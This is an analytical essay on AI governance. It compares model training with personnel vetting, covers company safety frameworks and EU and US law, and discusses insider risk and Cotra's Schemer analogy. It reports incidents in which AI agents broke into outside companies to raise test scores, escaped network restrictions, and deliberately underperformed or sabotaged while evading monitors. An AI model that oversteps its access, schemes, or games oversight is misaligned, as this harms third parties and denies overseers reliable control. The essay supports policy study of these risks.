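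### Checking each new version

Tuned models still need testing, even with withholding and screening in place. A service can rerun its safety tests on each one before giving the customer access. This also catches cases where a customer meant no harm but their data weakened the model's refusals, which may well be the more common case. Comparing the tuned model with its parent on the same tests is more informative than a pass mark because it shows what the training changed.

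Full tests for dangerous capabilities take too long to repeat on tens of thousands of slightly modified models. A sensible service would briefly test whether every tuned model still refuses harmful requests, and run the full tests only when the training touches biology, chemistry or security, or makes the model noticeably more capable. The short test would miss a model that behaves well on standard questions but badly on unusual ones, so the provider also has to monitor how customers use tuned models, as it does with the original.

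Every model the developer tunes itself should get the longer tests. There are few of these models, they go to people who will use them for risky work, and the company has often loosened their refusals on purpose. If the company expects a tuned model to be little more capable than the original, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber, the tests should check that. The company's interest in selling the product weakens any check it runs by itself. An outside review like METR's would help, particularly if the reviewers could see the thresholds.

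Nobody can check every version of an open-weight model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* discusses two techniques that might help to track these versions. A developer could hide a watermark in the weights to help it recognise altered copies, but further training can weaken or remove the mark. A developer could also publish a cryptographic proof that a particular private model achieved a certain test result, without revealing the weights. The proof could assure a customer that a service had tested the version on sale, but it applies only to that version, so anyone who retrained the model would need a new test and a new proof.

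## Recruiting and training people compared with building models

Governments had to decide whom to trust with dangerous abilities long before AI, in nuclear weapons work, pathogen research and aviation. Employers doing sensitive work usually check an applicant's past before teaching them the restricted part of the job and giving them access. An AI developer trains the model first, then examines it and decides who can use it. The developer can't vet the model before training, because it starts as a network of random numbers with no past or skills. By the time the developer can examine it, the model may already have a dangerous capability.

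### Three American screening systems

The US Department of Energy runs a Human Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear explosives or the most closely guarded nuclear material. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, a candidate needs the department's "Q" clearance and must then satisfy a supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist, a manager and a security specialist. Candidates take drug and alcohol tests, and anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible. Some jobs also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a lie-detector test. Candidates must be certified before they start work, and officials must resolve any doubt against the candidate.

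Certification lasts no more than 12 months, with checks in between. Staff have at most two hours to turn up for a random test. They must report worrying behaviour in themselves and in certified colleagues. A supervisor who reasonably believes someone is unreliable must take them off the work immediately and cut off their access to the material. Removal alone does not reduce the worker's pay, and anyone whose certification the department revokes can ask for a hearing.

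Before adding a job to the programme, managers must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make screening unnecessary, and adopt those controls where practicable. Under the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the programme's regulations expire after five years unless the department extends them, while many of its other regulations were given only one year. The rule was due to take effect in July 2026 unless it drew significant objections.

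US rules on dangerous pathogens control access to the material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* bars people from listed germs and toxins until the Attorney General has assessed their risk and federal officials have approved them. A person counts as having access if they could get hold of the agent, so the rule covers someone with a key to the freezer even if they never open it. Approval lasts at most three years, and the laboratory must tell the government immediately when someone's access ends. For the agents most likely to cause mass casualties if misused, the US health department's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added an assessment before access and continuing monitoring afterwards.

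The same rules require scientists to have suitable education, training or experience. Universities generally teach microbiology without any such assessment, so a scientist may have learned the relevant skills years before the government looks into their background. The later check still works because a trained scientist also needs the germ. An AI developer likewise trains a model before examining it and giving people access, so its process is much closer to this one than to the nuclear programme's.

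In flight training, the US government screens some people before they learn the skill. *Flight Training Security Program* (2024), a rule from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), recounts that several of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had taken flying lessons in the United States. Airlines can check the pilots they hire, but those checks miss a hijacker who never applies for a job. Congress therefore required anyone who is not a US citizen or national to pass a government review before a flight school may train them. TSA checks the student's immigration status and criminal record and consults intelligence records. The standard fee is $140, and an approval lasts five years.

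Congress's reasoning resembles METR's argument about stolen weights, since a check at the point of use does nothing about someone who never goes through it. But the flight-training review does not cover American citizens, and at first a school could begin lessons if the government missed its review deadline. In 2012 federal auditors told TSA to look for foreigners who had obtained pilot certificates without a review. TSA reports that its reviews have identified a number of potential threats, including some people who were already certified pilots. That is evidence that the reviews catch people, but not that they have prevented an attack.

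### The anthrax letters

Screening can fail even when the evidence is available. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two American senators, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The FBI attributed the attack to Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), genetic tests traced the spores to a batch that Ivins had created and looked after. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors sought an indictment, so no court tried the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

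CBS News' *Panel* reports that a court-ordered panel reviewed Ivins's medical records after his death and concluded that his long psychiatric history would have kept him from getting a security clearance, and therefore from working with anthrax, had investigators known of it. He left this history off his annual medical forms. But he named a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before joining the laboratory in 1980, and he signed waivers that would have given investigators access to the records. Investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or read the notes. Many colleagues saw his condition deteriorate in his last months at the laboratory and did not report it. The Army gave him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, and did not have to reinvestigate staff periodically until 2009.

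The panel had the benefit of hindsight. Most people with a psychiatric history are no danger to anyone, and a screen that excluded all of them would lose good scientists and lead others to hide their treatment. The panel's more useful finding is that investigators had ready access to the information both before and after the attacks but did not look at it.

Security was also spotty, and many people had access to anthrax, according to ProPublica's *Secret Reports*. The seven-year investigation considered more than 1,000 possible suspects and for a time focused on Steven Hatfill, another former researcher at the laboratory. The FBI later ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held the batch. Knowing who could reach one flask narrowed the search more than anything in a personnel file did. An AI company that records who has handled each copy of its weights would have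 the same advantage after a theft.

### Hiring someone you cannot vet

The best-known comparison between training a model and hiring staff is in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021). An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child sees no CVs and cannot check references, so must rely on whatever interview or work trial they can devise. Some applicants are "Saints", who sincerely want to look after the child's interests. "Sycophants" will do whatever pleases the child in the short term. "Schemers" have plans of their own and will behave well until they have the job.

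Each test the child might devise has a flaw. If applicants explain their strategies, the child cannot tell which strategies are good. If the child picks the applicant who makes the same decisions a child would, the company will fail. If each applicant runs the company for a trial period, a Sycophant or a Schemer can make the trial go well.

In the comparison, the child represents the developer and the hiring process represents training, which in effect searches through many possible models and keeps one that performs well. Training and screening are therefore the same step. The developer chooses a model by how it behaves, and a model can behave well for more than one reason.

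Cotra also describes how a Schemer might arise. In her example, a developer trains a model to design medicines. Early on, a better grasp of physics and chemistry nearly always improves its designs, so training may produce a model motivated to learn physics and chemistry rather than to help patients. Later the model knows enough to work out that it is in training and that its developers wanted something else. If it showed its real aim, they would train that aim out of it, so it acts helpfully until it is out of their control.

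Cotra also set out the optimists' objections. Advanced models may have no long-term goals, in which case the comparison treats them as too human. The model that training produces most easily may be an honest one. Developers could also reward models for exposing each other's bad behaviour, or practise on weaker models first. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* adds that the child could limit the new manager's authority or knowledge, or have the applicants criticise one another and then verify only simple facts.

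The incidents of 2026 fit the Sycophant better than the Schemer, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score. But this is weak evidence about later models, because a successful Schemer would be hard to recognise.

The comparison also understates what a developer can do. The child can judge applicants only by their outward behaviour, and developers in 2021 were largely in the same position. Developers can now also study a model's internal activity and written reasoning, and can test the same model thousands of times without it remembering earlier tests.

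### What each can learn, and what the record shows

Most of the checks in the Human Reliability Program have a rough equivalent in AI development:

| Check on a person | Nearest equivalent for a model | What the equivalent lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Background check before restricted training | Choosing and filtering the training data | Evidence of how the model will behave |
| Probation | Anthropic's 24-hour check before internal use | Time for rare or slow failures to appear |
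| Unannounced tests | Tests that resemble ordinary work | Certainty that the model does not recognise them |
| Reports from colleagues | Automated monitors | Independent knowledge of what is real, as when a monitor believes the model's own account |
| Yearly recertification | New tests after each change | Any hold over altered copies of published weights |
| Immediate removal | Shutting the model down | Any effect on stolen copies |

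An employer recruits people who have already finished most of their education, so it can withhold only what it would teach them itself, such as the weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments, information that the Department of Energy restricts to certified staff. A developer chooses all of its model's training data and could in principle filter out a whole subject.

People's knowledge is also limited without anyone having to restrict it. Someone who spends ten years on virology rarely has time to become an expert hacker too, so an attacker who needs both skills has to recruit a second person, who might refuse or reveal the plan. A model learns virology and programming in the same training run, and its developer must work to keep either one out.

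A background check relies on records that employers, courts, banks and doctors have made for their own purposes over many years. An applicant can lie on a form but cannot easily change a court record. A model's past consists almost entirely of training and tests that its developer arranged. The record of that past is far more complete than any personnel file, but much of it comes from settings designed to score the model. The model may act differently elsewhere, particularly if it can tell when it is being scored.

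People also know when someone is interviewing them, so the Human Reliability Program uses random tests and relies on supervisors and colleagues who see the person on ordinary days. Developers can similarly monitor models during internal use, when most of what a model does is real work rather than a test. But even complete records help only if somebody reads them. Investigators had permission to read Ivins's psychiatric notes and did not, and Anthropic at first overlooked its own records of its model's January break-in.

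### One person and many copies

A disloyal employee is one person with one set of passwords, but a model can run as thousands of copies at once. Because the copies share the same weights, a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them.

Suppose a company hires 1,000 people, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one is hostile is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the chance that any two particular employees are both hostile is one in a million, so requiring two people to approve each sensitive action, such as access to model weights, gives strong protection.

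Suppose the company instead runs 1,000 copies of one model, which has the same one in 1,000 chance of being hostile. The chance that any copy is hostile is only one in 1,000, but if one is, they all are. Requiring two copies to agree therefore adds no protection, because the chance that both are hostile is still one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times higher than for two people.

Real copies vary more than that, because they receive different instructions and see different things. At OpenAI, some agents declined to join in while others went on attacking. The right figure lies between the two extremes, and a company can move it towards the human one by having a different model, or a person, approve what the first model does.

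Copies can also make the developer's task easier, because one thorough examination covers every copy, whereas an employer has to vet 1,000 people one at a time and will vet some of them badly. But any problem the developer misses will be present in every copy.

### Punishment and departure

Employees usually have something to lose. Someone who steals a pathogen risks going to prison and losing their career and the respect of friends and family. These risks do not deter everyone, as the anthrax letters show, but they probably deter many people who are tempted.

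A model cannot be imprisoned and has no career to lose. The closest equivalent to punishment is retraining, which might teach a model of Cotra's Schemer type to hide its aims instead of giving them up. The law can still punish the developer, so deterrence has to target the company and its managers.

Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, points out that AI models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Much of an ordinary vetting questionnaire would therefore be pointless for a model. But a model can be fooled by things that would not fool most employees, such as the go-ahead that one of OpenAI's agents accepted from another.

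When an employee leaves, the employer can cancel their pass, and the pathogen rules require it to notify the government, but the employee keeps their knowledge. The former employee is still one person who works at human speed, whose skills fade and whom the police can arrest. A thief with stolen weights has the model's whole ability in a file that does not degrade and that anyone can copy.

### What is easier with a model

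A developer can do several things to a model that an employer can't do to a person. For example, it can undo part of a training run, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An employer who finds that a course has taught staff bad habits can only retrain them, which may not work.

A developer can also rerun an event with small changes to find out why it happened, as Anthropic did with parts of the Mythos 5 incident. Investigators could not do this with Ivins, and spent years reconstructing his movements and motives from laboratory records, emails and interviews.

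If a subject proves too dangerous, a developer can train a new model without it, though this may cost as much as training the first. It can also delete a model, if nobody else has a copy. A worker who loses certification in the Human Reliability Program can demand a hearing before an administrative judge, with lawyers and witnesses, and then appeal to a senior official. These protections are right for people, whose livelihoods are at stake, but they take time, whereas a developer can shut down a model that worries it the same day.

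Testing a model thousands of times costs far less than observing a person for a year, and it can reveal behaviour that appears once in a few thousand attempts. But every repetition has the same blind spots. If the model detects that it is being tested, 10,000 runs will measure precisely how it behaves under test, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Models and staff as insiders

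Some security specialists now argue that organisations should manage AI models much as they manage trusted staff. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) criticised the lack of meaningful exchange between AI and personnel security, although both fields were struggling with similar problems. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, such as vetting, from measures taken while it trusts them. It adds that most AI models have little ability to do physical damage directly, though robots are increasing that ability.

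*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), by Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, applies the US government's definition of insider risk to models. An insider has authorised access and does something that can damage national security, whether on purpose or by accident. A model can meet both conditions without a hostile aim, so an organisation can monitor models without first settling whether they have motives. This seems the right starting point, since Anthropic's models did serious harm while treating real companies as part of an exercise. Apollo Research notes that the US military's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users and that models now run on classified networks.

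The comparison between people and models works better for monitoring than for vetting. An organisation can limit a model's permissions, log its actions and remove it quickly, as it would with a person. It cannot do much of a background check, because the developer holds the model's history and may share little of it. A government agency that adopts a model has the same problem unless it can see the developer's records.

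The usual order of screening, then training, then access still suits the people who build models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI companies check staff for financial trouble, foreign contacts, criminal history, drug use, gaps in employment and behaviour on social media. It also recommends repeating the checks periodically and whenever someone's access to sensitive information changes significantly. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class vetting cannot remove the risk, because foreign agents in particular are hard to catch.

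Two features of the nuclear programme would transfer well. It covers contractors and subcontractors at every level, and outsiders first reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. It also requires managers to try other controls before they add a job to the programme. A company that gave thousands of engineers annual psychological interviews and random drug tests would lose many of them. It would do better to first cut the number of people who can reach the weights, then screen that smaller group more closely.

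### Why not control materials instead?

Societies teach chemistry, microbiology and programming to almost anyone who wants to learn. They guard plutonium, license laboratories and prosecute break-ins, but seldom check students' criminal records. The nuclear and pathogen rules both follow this pattern, while flight training is an exception introduced only after a catastrophe. On this view, a capable model is like a capable graduate, and controls should apply to access, including release. The argument is strong because the same knowledge is used to cure people and run the economy. Leaving virology out of a model's training would also affect more people than turning one student away from a flight school, because the model would be less useful to every researcher who asked it for help.

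Defenders of earlier gates can answer that a model operates on a much larger scale. A university lecturer may teach a few thousand students in a lifetime, each of whom needs years of study, while a company can offer a model to millions of people within days. However, all those users go through the company's servers, where access tiers and monitoring can stop misuse. Scale is therefore a good reason for a strong gate at release, but it supports an earlier one only if the weights might leave the company's control.

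A better reason to leave dangerous abilities out of models is that anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, which is impossible with a trained person, and release controls do not reach those copies. But rivals catch up, so leaving an ability out of one company's model delays its spread by only a few months unless other developers do the same.

An early gate is practical because only a handful of companies train the strongest models. TSA reviews flight students one by one, but a government could supervise these companies' training runs with a modest staff. However, some of the companies are in other countries. The flight-training rule covers schools outside the United States, which have a reason to comply if their students want American licences. A government has similar leverage over a foreign developer that sells in its market, but very little over one that publishes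 its weights for free. Supervising a few large companies would also not affect the thousands of people who fine-tune models.

How well control of materials works depends on the subject. Someone who learns about a pathogen from a model still has to obtain it and work with it, but someone who learns to attack software needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, because the targets are already online. The objection is therefore strong for biology and weak for hacking. But keeping a subject out of training works best for biological facts, where control of materials already provides a second barrier, and worst for general programming skill. It is still worth doing in biology because control of materials can fail. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the 2001 anthrax attacker had permission to handle the material.

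The weights could also count as a dangerous material. Under the definition in the pathogen rules, anyone who could obtain them would have access, even without running the model. The government would approve each of these people for a limited period, and the company would have to report when anyone's access ended. This control would not limit what a model learns, but it would apply from the first saved copy with a dangerous capability, months before release. Even a society that prefers to control materials would therefore need a gate during training. It would also need some control over internal use, because a germ stays in the freezer until someone takes it out, while OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to.

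## Company policies and laws: the stage at which each one applies

Some company and government rules for AI developers already apply before release. When a rule takes effect depends mostly on what triggers it. A rule triggered by a sale never applies to a model that stays inside the company, but one triggered by a test result or the amount of computing used in training can apply months before a sale. Enforcement matters as much as timing, and most rules that cover training were written by the companies themselves, which can change them.

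### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

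For models rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have security controls during development and strong safeguards against misuse before release. Models rated High in cybersecurity also need safeguards against their own harmful actions before large-scale internal use. A High rating in self-improvement triggers only the security controls.

The Critical threshold applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In all three subjects, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard when it published this version in April 2025.

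Only OpenAI can enforce its Preparedness Framework. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the company with covering misbehaving models in internal use, but calls the framework a weak commitment because OpenAI rarely specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

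### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In an early comparison of three companies' safety policies, METR found conditions for halting development as well as release. Anthropic has since loosened its own. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to do this regardless of what its rivals do. The company now commits to delaying development only when it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

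Version 3 relies more on disclosure. Every few months Anthropic publishes a risk report that covers all the models it has released. The report must also cover a model in internal use if Anthropic itself determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, but this determination does not trigger a pause.

Under this rule, a model can go from internal use to announcement between two risk reports. For Mythos Preview, that period was six weeks. Anthropic published version 3 and its first risk report on the day staff began using Mythos Preview as an agent, and the report did not mention the model. Whether the rule required it to depends on which came first that day, and on when Anthropic concluded that the model was riskier than its public ones. The 24-hour check was a stronger control than the report.

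Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google tests for early signs of them during development. When a model reaches one, the company strengthens security and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before release. For abilities that speed up AI research, it must also prepare a safety case before large-scale internal use. Reaching a level does not by itself stop training, so the framework is closer to OpenAI's rules for High models than to those for Critical models. Google's own governance bodies decide whether a safety case is good enough.

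### The August 2026 pause

Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rule for Critical models. On 7 August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. Acting on that doubt was sensible, because if a company had to prove that a model was dangerous before the rule applied, it could avoid the rule by testing less.

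OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cybersecurity.

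The Hugging Face incident had already led OpenAI to stop some training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Because the incident and the Critical threshold overlapped as causes, the episode does not show how much work the threshold would have stopped without the public embarrassment a few weeks earlier.

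The restrictions slowed OpenAI's work. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitored. If monitoring showed a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that many Astra training runs and tests remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, gave no date for resuming work, telling reporters that teams would wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

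At the same time, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wanted one set of rules for both training and release, and safeguards earlier in development.

### What let the work resume

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment. It still held back some smaller experimental runs. It formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI said its safeguards now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the test its framework sets for release.

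Some of the evidence was encouraging. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the exercise that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. With its ordinary safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI stressed that it had asked the model to hide in most of these tests. But reading the model's reasoning was one of the protections that had allowed training to resume, and it had become less reliable with Astra, the model that required it.

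*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calls the condition for resuming circular. The framework required OpenAI to stop until it specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but OpenAI also decided what that standard was. The post points out that OpenAI never published the standard and argues that companies should publish their criteria before they rate a model. This criticism is fair because, although OpenAI did delay its own research and bear the expense, outsiders can't tell whether the conditions for ending the pause were strict.

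The new requirements failed within a month. On 20 September a research model in training got past the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. In November it disclosed that it had since built a control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI later extended its safety checks. On 28 September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It was still developing a framework to make this a formal requirement. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. The company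 had also cut its most advanced training off from the live internet and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work.

Outsiders have a limited role in these checks. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out the terms for their work on its premises. METR's work focuses on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers.

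Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give them the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The assessors' findings can therefore embarrass the company, but none of the announced terms lets them stop a training run.

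### The EU AI Act and the research exemption

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that a model will reach it. Companies plan their computing well ahead, so this duty can apply before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

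These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to run lighter tests at set points during development. On paper, this puts a check at every stage, but the company makes the judgement and the Commission reviews it afterwards.

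Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the tests in which models attacked outside organisations in 2026. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some of them think it does. On that reading, the Act never applied to the prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to sell it.

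The text also supports the opposite reading. Developers must assess risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale, and according to the preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. An exemption for models not yet on the market may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the models in the July test, because OpenAI had begun supplying it to selected customers in June. That depends on whether OpenAI had offered it in Europe by the time of the test.

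Article 2 does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a closed test reaches the real world without being part of such a trial, so this rule is of limited help to the Commission.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. If the exemption turns out to cover the tests, the Act will do little about models that never go on sale in Europe.

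### California and New York

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers internal use more explicitly. It has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its developer's oversight. These larger companies must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

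Companies must by law follow the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise can become binding, which gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI complies with the law through a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around OpenAI's oversight. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is too high. The instruction to halt development at the Critical threshold is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as covering practices that sometimes go beyond the law.

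SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a similar break-in might count only under that last item, depending on how the state interprets it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

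Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments agreed with the legislature made its approach similar. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires a company to get permission before training a model or using it internally.

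California went further by relying on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, the first state suit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely and to pay for its violations.

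CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation, saying it answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had been transparent and that California was singling it out over a problem every major developer had found. No court has tested the allegations.

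If California wins, courts could supervise the testing stage without any new AI law. But such a suit begins only after something has gone wrong and the public has found out, so it deters careless testing but provides no check beforehand.

### Federal action in Washington

The federal government has intervened mostly at release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a framework that would let officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that the framework was still incomplete. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

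Events that month made it look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had released the models days earlier, complied by taking both offline until 1 July. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI agreed to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that, in practice, the government was licensing models.

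In principle, export controls can apply before a model is released. American rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the government could use them to limit which of a company's staff may work with an unreleased model. In June the government acted against models already on sale, and the announced restriction covered who could use them, not how Anthropic had trained or tested them.

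The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, applies at an earlier stage, but its commitments are voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) OpenAI says the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls, and cites it as a reason for bringing in its four assessors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

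### For and against earlier rules

Supporters of binding rules on training and internal use can cite the summer of 2026, when the worst incidents involved models that had not been released or were running without the public version's safeguards. OpenAI's policy had a gate at the training stage, but the company wrote the criteria and decided when it had met them.

Pausing alone is also expensive. OpenAI's two announced halts to training lasted 25 days in total. A common rule would spread the cost across companies. OpenAI made this argument around the start of December, when Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits like those Pachocki proposed. They did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. Hours earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had presented ideas for laws on the pace of development.

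Enforcement is the main difficulty. A model's release is public, but its training takes place inside data centres, and a regulator needs the company's records to know what the model can do. If the California complaint is accurate, even a subpoena may not produce those records quickly. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own problems would also have missed Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in, because Anthropic itself overlooked it.

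Lawmakers also have to choose a trigger that works early. The European and state laws use the amount of computing because it is easy to measure during training. But it is a crude guide to danger, and test results, which are a better guide, arrive late. A rule could use both, with computing triggering a duty to notify and secure the weights, and test results triggering stronger limits.

Disclosing what an unreleased model can do makes theft more likely, as METR conceded. California avoids this risk by having companies send their summaries to the state in confidence, but then outside experts cannot check them. Governments can also withhold information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) describes how little the public knew about the federal testing arrangements by November.

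Early limits can also slow safety research. OpenAI's stricter requirements in August stopped some of its alignment work until engineers moved it to more secure systems, although the company moved that work before other work. A rule that treated all training runs alike would do more damage at universities and small firms, which train far less capable models. The thresholds in the European and state laws exempt nearly all of them, so this objection applies mainly to rules without such thresholds.

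A government could also misuse the power to stop training. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable 5. He found no risk in the model that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not share. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court after it labelled the company a national security risk. Requiring a licence for each training run would give officials far more leverage over a company they disliked. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but the government imposed June's restrictions before it had finished its framework.

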